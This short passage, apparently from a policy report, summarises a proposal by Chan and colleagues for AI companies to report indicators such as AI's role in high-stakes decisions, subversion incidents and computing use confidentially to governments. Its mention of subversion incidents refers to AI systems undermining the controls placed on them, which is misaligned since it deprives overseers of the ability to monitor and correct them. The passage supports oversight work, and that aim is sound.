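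Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive indicators confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. The most promising indicators are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing use and the capital share. Publishing only totals would protect trade secrets, but one company's acceleration could be hidden by slower progress at others, so officials would need to see each company's figures. Outside groups can already estimate headcount and computing use from public sources. Those estimates may reveal a large shift in resources, but they can't show whether unreleased models are speeding up research.
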